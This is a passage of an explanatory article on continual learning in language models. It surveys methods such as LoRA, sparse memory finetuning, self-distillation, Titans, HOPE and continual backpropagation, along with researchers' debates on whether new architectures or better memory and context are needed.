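$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a table of 2,048 by 8,192, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, the two together contain about 328,000, or 2% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

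While the adapter is on, however, it affects every input. In the two-weight example, freezing the weights at (1, 1) and training an addition of (2, 0) for task B would make the unit behave as if its weights were (3, 1), so it would still answer 4 on task A. Switching the adapter off for task A would fix this, but users' requests aren't labeled with the adapter they need, and some require old and new knowledge at once. Dan Biderman and co-authors found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

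A developer can give the old abilities firmer protection by widening the network. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, replaced each table of weights with a larger one:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \\ W^{21} & W^{22} \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row processes the original part of the signal, and its zero block stops the new part from affecting the result. The new weights in the bottom row can use the original signal but can't change it. The Samsung SDS team widened a Llama model with about a billion weights and trained it on Korean text. With the zero block fixed, the original signal stayed the same throughout training. In a rival design that inserts whole layers, the signal changed abruptly after about 1,000 training steps, and the model became much worse at predicting English.

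Complete protection limited how much Korean the widened model could learn. When the zero block could change in some of the upper layers, the model learned more Korean but forgot more English, and the forgetting rose exponentially with the number of layers allowed to change. The best compromise ran a protected path and an adaptable path together and chose between them for each token. It balanced the two languages better than full fine-tuning or LoRA did.

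### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each new fact to a tiny part of the network. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one middle layer with a pool of a million memory slots. Each token looks up only a few slots, much as attention picks out relevant words, but the slots are weights that training can change.

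Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The team therefore scored each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

The first factor is slot $i$'s share of all lookups for the new material. In the second, $|B|$ is the number of samples of ordinary text, here 1,000, and $n(i)$ is the number of those samples that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 samples use scores zero, no matter how often the new material uses it, so training doesn't update it. The team updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step, or 0.05% of the pool.

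They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general questions that the training hadn't covered. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, and the model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other methods. In another test, the model read 1,824 Wikipedia passages one at a time. Sparse updates again matched the other methods on the new material, with less loss of performance elsewhere.

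This is probably the clearest published demonstration that a better choice of weights to update reduces forgetting. Part of the gain came from a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, but the advantage remained when all the methods used the same one. An 11% loss after 1,000 facts would still matter to a system meant to learn for years, although gentler updates reduced the loss. To teach each fact, the team also had to fill a training batch with dozens of paraphrases of it, whereas the newsletter editor stated her rule about "AGM" once.

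Sparse memory finetuning originally required a model built with memory slots from the beginning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to pretrained models instead. These models adapted quickly and forgot little. With full fine-tuning, models learned less, and their scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell sharply.

### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the text it trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning uses text the model didn't write, and it penalises the model heavily for any passage to which the model assigns a low probability. An answer with a probability of one in two adds 0.7 to the error, while an answer with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards the wording least like its own, which damages its other abilities.

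Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produced, which is called on-policy training, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the original model. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) describes an experiment on models that handle both images and text. Fine-tuning them on seven tasks in a row caused considerable forgetting, but reinforcement learning on the same sequence preserved performance on the earlier tasks almost completely.

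Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and much office work has no automatic score. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to do on-policy training with worked examples alone. They use one model in two roles. The student sees only the question, and the teacher is the same model with an expert's answer in its context window. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token of that answer, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. In symbols, it reduces

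$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the expert's answer, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In effect, the method takes what a model can do with an example in front of it and trains the model to do the same without the example.

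This works only if the teacher is good. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with seven billion weights succeeded 42% of the time alone and every time with the expert's answer in its context. It could have been copying the answer, so the team read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the original model was also only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers in the usual way, so the student had to change less to match it.

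Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it started on the next, but with self-distillation it learned and kept all three, along with its existing unrelated abilities. The team also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach models about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after their training data ended. Across both kinds of test, self-distillation led to higher accuracy on the new material and much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

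*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to programming, with a teacher that receives feedback such as error messages. In a control experiment, the student only imitated the teacher's successful programs. It learned less and forgot more than a student that trained on its own attempts. Both students had the same teacher, so the second student's advantage must have come largely from training on its own work.

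Training on a model's own answers also has a drawback. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's usual approaches and suppress rare ones that are sometimes useful. Self-distillation also depends on the original model's ability, because a teacher that can't make sense of an expert's example can't pass on what it shows. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that proponents have claimed "near seamless" continual learning for such methods. Learning three skills in a row is encouraging, but it is far short of the hundred small tasks that the biologist in Patel's story does each day.

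### Does the cost rise with generality?

Baseten, which hosts and trains models for businesses, argues that this gap will be hard to close in a general model because continual learning gets harder the more abilities the model has to keep. Drawing on Beren Millidge, it describes a network in which one part produces a signal for danger and another part has learned to respond to it. If training changes the signal, the second part responds wrongly. Baseten says the brain avoids this by fixing its internal channels in childhood, so that later learning has to fit them. A model that handles only insurance claims has few other abilities for an update to disturb, but any update to a general model may break something unrelated. People cope by specialising, so a surgeon doesn't usually also know tax law.

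Baseten considers continual learning "essentially solved" for a single well-defined task, because a company can keep collecting examples and retrain when conditions change. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) supports a version of this claim with five years of data from Bosch, where models had to predict maintenance needs across 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while old ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much sensor data to store and replay. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

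The argument about general models is less well supported. Baseten says the overhead grows faster than the range of abilities, but it reasons from analogy and sells infrastructure for the specialised models it expects to win. The replay experiment is evidence against this, since a general model with 10 billion weights absorbed new text with almost no loss, though its developers had to retrain it on old text as well. A direct test would be to teach several models the same new task while varying how many old abilities each has to keep.

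If Baseten is right, businesses will use thousands of narrow models that each keep learning, with a routing program to choose among them. That would be useful, but it would lose much of the benefit Patel expected from learning on the job, where one system combines what it learns from many different jobs.

### What the researchers still do for the model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on an algorithm he helped develop to counter loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Even if he is right, a system that learns on the job also needs abilities that these experiments don't test.

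In the experiments on language models, researchers picked the trivia facts, collected the expert answers and chose when to train. Bing Liu, the textbook author, put this reliance on people near the top of the unsolved problems in a January 2026 interview with Transformer. He said existing methods still rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data, and on careful arrangements to determine which parts of it to update and when. A system that learned as people do would have to gather training data from its own experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. Most research on weight updates concentrates on the last of these requirements.

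Choosing what to learn is difficult even in the newsletter example. One editing session might contain the rule about "AGM", a joke, a resident's complaint and a date the editor mistyped. Only the rule should change how the assistant writes, but nothing in the text distinguishes it from the rest. One proposed method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, reduces the size of an update wherever the model is confident and the new text contradicts it. This prevents a lot of forgetting and would protect the model from the wrong date. But Baseten objects that some confident beliefs ought to change, such as when a country elects a new president, and the method would shrink those updates too.

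Dan Biderman, who led the study of LoRA, now runs a company called Engram with Jessy Lin, who led the work on memory slots. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he said that a person should write down last year's hotel room number, if she needs it at all, but that the password to her home is worth remembering for years. He said nobody yet knows how to decide what should go into a model's weights and what should stay in notes.

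Liu also warned that systems with several parts learning at once can become "really hard to control", because when something goes wrong, nobody can tell which part caused it.

### What companies had released by December 2026

No leading laboratory is known to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay optimistic about such models, acknowledged that no frontier model could do this. Released products still rely on stored notes. Claude Code, for example, writes down its users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

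The essay also identifies an economic obstacle. A company normally saves money by serving many users at once with a single copy of a model's weights, and it would lose that saving if each user's weights were different. Adapters reduce the problem because they sit on top of a shared model, and each takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, by Transformer's estimate. The essay predicted that the first commercial uses would come where one update can serve many people, such as all the employees of a company.

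Engram is building this kind of product. It trains an adapter for each team on the team's documents and conversations, and it has worked with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. It mostly uses open models because it needs direct access to the weights. Biderman said that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where a leading model needs 100,000, because the trained model doesn't have to search the files first.

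Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (4 November 2026) reports tests in a simulated law firm with about 100 million tokens of files, a simulated office-supplies business and Engram's own Notion workspace. In each, a separate program had already written notes on the files. Engram used reinforcement learning to train an adapter on practice questions, then tested the model on different questions. The trained model was 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same model with the same notes but no training, and it also beat leading models that had the notes. Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as producing the notes.

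After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, a model trained once on the original notes still did better than an untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies for using notes, such as when to check the original document, and had not just memorised their contents. This is evidence that changing the weights can add something to a good set of notes. But the weights changed in a planned training run on questions with scored answers, not during ordinary work. The founders said on the podcast that everyone was still waiting for the first proof of concept of an AI intern that improves as people teach it.

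Some research aims to take people out of the updating process. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and co-authors, in which a model with 27 billion weights chooses which of them to change and makes the changes itself. The researchers tested it by giving it a damaged version of the model to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Downes thinks people may one day regard the paper as a turning point. However, repairing damage is easier than learning a job, because a working version of the model once existed and the researchers know what a successful repair would be.

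In August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence for his optimism about continual learning. He gave no date for a solution, but progress on forgetting since then partly supports him. Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, no released product has one in the narrow sense. Whether one exists in the broad sense depends on whether automatic notes count as satisfying. They would not satisfy Engram's founders, who want the model itself to be better at the job than it was the day before.

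## The argument for new architectures, and the designs proposed

Most methods for updating a trained model leave the transformer as it is or attach something to it. Several prominent researchers think these methods only patch a system that is limited by its design or its training method, though they disagree about which. The difference matters because a new training method might work on existing networks, while a new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch.

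### A new network or a new way of training?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, three AI researchers discussed what should come after making models ever bigger. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Yejin Choi of Stanford University said that AI did brilliantly on bar exams and olympiad mathematics, yet nobody would trust it with a tax return because it might click the wrong button. She blamed the practice of training models once, on whatever data developers have. Models trained this way work where data is plentiful and fail where it is scarce, as in safety, where there are few examples of the tricks people use to get round a model's rules.

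Choi wanted models to learn during use. Introductory courses teach that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", she said, but a baby learns while acting in the world from the day it is born. She also wanted models to get more out of less data by thinking harder about it, which she described as "trading off data with the compute". Current models absorb the text they receive, whereas people are curious about how the world works and try to find out. She called for an entirely different way of learning, but her argument does not require a different architecture. Self-distillation, for instance, already uses extra computation to get more from each worked example, and it runs on ordinary transformers.

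Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal wants to change how AI is trained, which might not require replacing the transformer. He wants reliability more than new abilities, and his project, Scientist AI, aims to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. He said it "could be the same kind of architecture" as today's, with a new training objective and differently prepared data. The objective would reward honest predictions that, like those from the laws of physics, don't depend on whom they help. Such a predictor could estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block it if so.

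Eric Xing, president of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that trains its own large models, blames the architecture. He compares what language models know to book knowledge. On a hike in the Austrian Alps, chatbot advice and a map on his phone didn't help him once deep snow hid the path. He thinks such situations require a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and plans accordingly. In MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026), he calls existing world models "still very primitive" and says their architecture is "a direct offspring of the language model".

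Xing's evidence came from video generators, which at the time produced clips of ten seconds to a minute. He argued that they stop there because they lose track of what they have shown, not because they run out of memory. Anyone can test this by asking for a view that turns through a full circle and checking whether the last frame matches the first. He wants models that keep a record of the state of the scene and combine continuous signals with symbols, so that they can reason at several levels of detail. The test reveals a weakness but not its cause, and training on longer videos might fix the problem without a new architecture.

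Xing also mentioned Yann LeCun, whose joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is behind many current world models. A JEPA system learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it doesn't have to guess unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. JEPA systems for images and video have used transformers, so his objection is at least as much to the training objective as to the network.

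### A world too big to learn in advance

Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, on the view that learning must never stop. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any learner in it, if only because it contains many other learners of similar complexity. Every learner therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the learner is in, so the learner has to keep adjusting its approximation as it moves around.

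On this view, neither more training before release nor artificial training data can solve the problem. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the pair, Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echo, as a bat does. Before anyone could generate useful artificial training data for it, experts would have to work out what that data should contain. They wouldn't have to do this for a drone that learned from its own flights. Javed doesn't object to training a model on human text first, as long as it keeps learning afterwards.

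The hypothesis is a good reason to expect any frozen model to be wrong about some part of the world. It doesn't show that the weights have to change, because a model can also adapt through notes and context. Sutton replied that training the weights originally formed new concepts, and that this process should continue. Javed pointed to people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. Javed's example resembles Steven Byrnes's linear algebra argument, since in both cases the learner has to rebuild a foundation, which is much harder than adding a fact.

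Javed did accept one commercial product, the programming tool Cursor, as continual learning. Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. He considered this inefficient for anyone who wants to teach the model something specific, because that person has to compete with everyone else's data.

### From reinforcement learning to architecture

Jerry Tworek reached a similar position at OpenAI, where he had believed that reinforcement learning on a large enough scale was the last piece missing for AGI, which in 2024 he thought might arrive the following year. He then saw test scores rise without a matching improvement in reliability outside the laboratory. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a video interview, gives an explanation close to Sutskever's: researchers train and test models on similar tasks, so scores are bound to rise. When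 users bring a problem that nobody anticipated, the laboratory has to collect the failures and train again, which led Tworek to conclude that the laboratory was doing the learning, not the model.

Tworek also came to doubt that more reinforcement learning would change this. Practising a football kick is close to reinforcement learning, because the player tries it, watches the ball and adjusts. But someone studying mathematics reads definitions, compares them and thinks about them, often without any reward to confirm that she is right. He thinks the brain combines several ways of learning, which conflicts with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that learning on the job is much like reinforcement learning.

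Tworek now runs Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. They want an architecture with its own learning procedure, which the developer would train along with the rest of the model. It should learn from a few examples, as in-context learning does, and keep what it learns, as fine-tuning does. They don't insist on abandoning the transformer. In August 2026 they were describing requirements rather than a finished design.

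Anil also objected to the transformer's limited depth, which Byrnes's argument relies on too. A transformer has a few dozen to about a hundred layers, and it can carry out only that many steps in a row before it must produce output. Writing out its reasoning lets it carry out more. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers can carry out up to 80,000 steps in a row. But it has to write those tokens one after another, which makes hard questions slow and expensive to answer. Anil regards written reasoning as a workaround for a fault in the architecture. If so, the workaround is very successful, and his objection is mainly to the time and expense.

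*The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (Hahn and Raghavan, 2026) adds a mathematical argument to these arguments from experience. It starts from a theorem about a network of fixed design that makes a limited number of weight updates for each task. If each new task differs enough from the one before, the network eventually becomes unable to represent them all. The unit with two weights had a simple version of this problem, since no setting of its weights could solve a third task.

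Their remedy is to search for a better network size at each new task and transfer the old knowledge into the resized network. On several kinds of small network, this improved performance by up to a hundredfold compared with a fixed design. However, the experiments changed the architecture only by changing the number of neurons. A developer could do the same to a transformer, much as the Samsung team did when it widened a Llama model. The theorem also doesn't establish how many tasks a network with a trillion weights could learn before the problem appeared.

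### Titans and the memory that changes as it reads

Google's researchers have published the most detailed designs. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) addresses how much computation attention needs for long texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Titans applies attention only to a short stretch of text at a time, and compresses everything earlier into a small separate network, the memory, whose weights change as the model reads.

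For each token $x_t$, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, which are lists of numbers. The key is roughly a label, and the value is the information filed under it. The memory $M$ should produce the value when it receives the key, and its error is

$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The memory then changes according to two equations:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\, g_t$$

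$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the error, or how the error changes with each of the memory's weights. The team calls it surprise, because it is large when a token doesn't fit what the memory already holds. The number $\theta_t$ sets how much the current surprise counts. The number $\eta_t$ sets how much earlier surprise carries over, because important details often follow a surprising word without being surprising themselves. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes all three numbers from the text as it reads, using a method it learned before release.

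Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 2. The gradient is −4. If $\theta_t$ is 0.25, with no fading and no surprise carried over, the weight rises to 1. When the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −2 and the weight rises to 1.5. Each repetition changes the memory less, so the fortieth mention of a new treasurer in a file of old newsletters would hardly change it, though the first would have changed it a good deal.

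The team trained models with between 170 million and 760 million weights. At the largest size, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. The strongest rival, which combined attention with a simpler kind of memory, reached 51.4%. Titans had a much bigger advantage on long texts. In the hardest version of a test that hides one item in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the best version of Titans found the item 95.2% of the time. Three rival designs that also compress what they read never found it. The comparison didn't include an ordinary transformer.

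Titans resembles continual learning in the narrow sense because it changes some of its weights during use, but its memory normally starts afresh with each new text. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, states that typically no lasting learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared, so it calls the process memorization rather than training. An assistant built this way would forget the "AGM" rule between March and April, just as a frozen one does.

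Keeping the memory's contents might not be enough either. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans because Google had not released its code. They trained it on part of a collection of news articles, then froze everything except the memory, which kept learning. After 50 passes the model's scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then they slowly fell. The team suspects that the frozen network kept producing keys and values as before, and that these no longer suited the changing memory.

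The memory did help with other tasks. When the model predicted which film a person would watch next, adding the memory raised its ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, almost level with an established transformer-based system. The models tested were weak, guessing only about one hidden word in eighteen correctly, so larger models may not share their failure to learn from new articles. The test on new articles is still the most direct test of whether the memory can learn anything lasting.

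A developer may be able to use such a memory without training a new model from scratch. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds one to an already trained language model, where it replaces the long-range part of attention. The modified model needed less computation to run and could handle longer texts on certain tasks.

### Nested Learning and HOPE

The Google group's next design does try to make learning last. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformer as a system whose parts update at only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing after the context ends. The feedforward blocks, which sit between the attention layers and store much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. The team wanted to add speeds between these two.

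It therefore replaced each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for the weights of block $\ell$, and $C^{(\ell)}$ for its interval in tokens, the rule is

$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta^{(\ell)}_t\, f(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t)$$

whenever $i$ is a multiple of $C^{(\ell)}$. Otherwise the block stays as it is. Here $f$ is the error signal, such as the gradient, and $\eta$ is the step size. Over a text of 100,000 tokens, a block with an interval of 500 would change 200 times and a block with an interval of 10,000 would change ten times. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it and can help to restore it.

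The team built a model on this idea, called HOPE, which puts a modified version of Titans in front of the chain. The rules that turn a token into a key and a value are fixed after training in Titans, but in HOPE they also change as the model processes text, so it can adjust how it learns as well as what it stores.

The team trained HOPE from scratch at two sizes, 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and compared it with a transformer and an attention-free version of Titans. The table gives percentages, and its first two rows are averages over eight tests of language and common sense.

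| Test | Transformer | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 760 million weights | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Average, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Extracting facts from web pages | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| Extracting facts from regulatory documents | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Finding an item among similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

HOPE's lead on the general tests grew with model size. But the transformer was far better at finding exact details in a text, because attention keeps the whole text available and HOPE compresses it. A version that kept ordinary attention and added only the multi-speed blocks scored 60.8 in the last test, about the same as the transformer. Removing the multi-speed blocks from HOPE lowered its average on common-sense tests by only 0.8 points, so most of its advantage on ordinary benchmarks comes from other parts of its design.

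One of the team's puzzles is relevant to Anil's complaint about depth. Models had to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, which requires keeping a running count. The transformer scored 46.4% on one set of strings and zero on another, while HOPE and the LSTM were always right. The LSTM, a design from 1997, fell out of favour partly because it is slow to train. HOPE's designers claim to have recovered its ability to solve such puzzles while keeping training fast.

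The tests of continual learning used larger models. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama models with about three and eight billion weights, converted their feedforward blocks to the multi-speed kind and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort text into a growing set of categories, with 150 kinds of customer request in one task and 77 kinds of banking question in another. The converted models were more accurate than the same Llama models using in-context learning, and they beat elastic weight consolidation.

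In another test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied on in-context learning handled either language alone, but its performance collapsed when it learned one after the other. After learning both in sequence, the version of HOPE with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the in-context learner's results on each language alone. This is the best evidence for the design, because the test measures forgetting directly and performance improved as the team added levels.

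The roboticist Chris Paxton, however, compared HOPE's 1.3 billion weights with the estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and said HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The Llama experiments weaken his point about size, but sorting bank queries is still a narrow task. Transformer noted that none of the tests measured whether HOPE could learn a new skill in a realistic setting. Bing Liu thought the design reduced forgetting only a little and said the idea behind it was not new. When an investor asked Behrouz how close his work came to continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

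*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from his group, explains part of that doubt. It says that HOPE only postpones forgetting when it passes knowledge to slower blocks, because the model's capacity stays the same while the material accumulates. It adds that this process reinforces whatever the model recalls often, without integrating new knowledge with old.

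They propose that a model should alternate between use and a period they call sleep. During sleep, the system activates unused weights in the slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then generates its own practice material, using reinforcement learning to guide the choice, and trains on it. Experiments on absorbing facts and continual learning favoured this approach. The design is consistent with Hahn and Raghavan's view that a system that keeps learning eventually has to grow.

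Other groups have adapted these designs without making them much bigger. *Proteus* (2026) made HOPE with attention more reliable on long texts, at the same two sizes of 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. *Mela* (2026) tested a different memory that updates during use, in models of up to 1.2 billion weights. *VisionHOPE* (2026) moved HOPE's self-modifying part to images, and had to limit the size of its updates to keep them stable. A year after *Nested Learning*, these follow-ups don't show what happens when a developer trains such a model from scratch at commercial size.

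### Continual backpropagation

Sutton is also worried about loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves a network less able to learn. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training changes the weights so that this sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so the training rule doesn't adjust them and the unit keeps outputting zero.

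Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the error, can't revive such a unit. Sutton argues that a network's random starting weights give training a variety of units to build on, and that long training uses this variety up. His algorithm, continual backpropagation, works as usual but also keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones with random weights. Ordinary training then strengthens the new units that turn out to be useful. If a new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does.

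This keeps a network able to learn but doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. To protect it, Sutton would give every weight its own step size and let the system learn those sizes from experience. Most weights would end up with tiny steps, so a new example would barely change them. This would not have helped the unit with two weights, where learning task B changed only $w_1$, which task A also needed. A smaller step would only have slowed the damage. The method might work in a large network, where some weights matter little to old tasks and could change quickly.

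Javed doesn't think anyone can add these methods to an existing language model, because the step sizes have to develop alongside the knowledge they protect. Oak Lab would have to train a new model from scratch. He also expects the first results to be worse than those of current systems, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. Sutton hopes to have the two methods working together within a couple of years.

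### Would a new architecture take long to arrive?

People who think language models can't lead to AGI often conclude that it must be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts their premise for the sake of argument and rejects the conclusion. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. In its usual form, the chance of having to wait longer than $t$ years is

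$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago. With $a = 9$, there is an even chance of another advance of that size within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years. He thinks the wait may be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and research should speed up further once AI can contribute.

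The rule is crude because its answer depends on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the 2024 models that reason before answering, and counting from those would give a 25% chance of a similar advance within eight months. An advance as important as the transformer might also have nothing to do with learning after release. The calculation shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't have to mean a long wait, but it can't predict when a particular ability will arrive.

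Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a new design as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he expects there would be "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals already available. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building up computing power, which now exists.

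Javed agrees that the laboratories won't switch while their products are improving. But he expects new methods to do worse before they do better. If he is right, a company could reject a design after a few months of trials even though it would eventually have outperformed the existing ones. Alexander's short delay also depends on at least one of the available proposals working at full size. Titans and HOPE could be candidates, and a laboratory with enough computing power could test either one by training it at a hundred times its published size.

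## The argument that better context, memory and tools are enough

Designs such as Titans and HOPE are based on the idea that AI needs a new place to store what it learns. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks existing models mostly lack information that their users could give them. Replying to Patel in Interconnects in 2025, he called learning on the job "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

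Lambert objected to judging models by whether they reason and learn the way people do. He thinks language models reason in their own way, though critics used to say they didn't reason because they don't do it as people do. He thinks they will learn in their own way too. He compared the industry to aviation after the Wright brothers, when engineers had stopped trying to build a bird and were progressing toward the 737. He also doubted that the goal should be a drop-in replacement for an employee, since a tool that makes the employee better may be worth more.

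His main evidence was that hardly anyone had given a model the full context of a job. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything he had published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context window, but he had never tried it. He thought people like Patel were mostly asking for one answer at a time. Complex work would need something closer to deep research, in which a model reads many sources before it answers, with all of a person's recent work as the sources. No tool at the time collected that material. He bet that an equivalent of Claude Code for his newsletter, with every post tagged by topic and performance, could easily suggest useful changes to the format.

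An experiment that nobody has run isn't evidence for or against today's models. Lambert conceded that without better memory features, language models were "hopeless" at continual learning. He also thought that hard scientific work, such as new biological research, would still require training, because the internet has no large record of people doing it step by step. His argument therefore covers many office jobs, including co-editing his newsletter, but it doesn't imply superintelligence.

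### If models stopped improving

Zvi Mowshowitz went further than Lambert, arguing that models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level, with no continual learning, would still transform the world because people would reorganise work around what the models do well. He also thought Patel had underestimated how much effort it takes to train a person. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and years of residency, and many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in for their first few years. Few companies put that much effort into one AI system, since a better model might soon make the work obsolete. If progress stalled, that effort would start to make sense.

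One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that models that stopped improving would still be a very big deal by ordinary standards, but not by the standards of people who expect AI to remake civilisation. This disagreement is partly about what "transform" means.

When Patel complained about his editing tools in a May 2025 interview, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic asked whether he had given the model enough context and the means to fetch more. Bricken said people need help too, and that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a video of someone using it. He predicted that white-collar work would be automated within five years without further progress, even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Patel disputed this, but Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas agreed, arguing that the salaries at stake are so large that collecting the data would easily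 pay for itself.

Their prediction runs to May 2030. It differs from Lambert's because it involves collecting data on every task and training on it, which changes a model's weights. If Bricken is right, existing algorithms are enough, but a frozen model with notes may not be. The hard case for him is someone like Patel's biologist, whose hundred small tasks change from day to day. Douglas said it would take a few years to learn whether text in the context window was enough or whether the weights also had to change for each use. He said developers had so far explored only the text.

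### How a memory system works

In *Continual Learning*, Letta, a company that sells memory software, describes today's agents as "weights plus context". *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay also posted on the forum LessWrong, explains how far an agent might improve through its context alone, without any theoretical breakthrough. Lambert's imagined newsletter assistant is an example of such an agent.

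The harness first records the work, including drafts, Lambert's edits, his instructions and the number of people who read each post. Text uses few tokens, but a recording of his screen would use many. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research group Epoch AI, assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, so one million tokens cover about half an hour.

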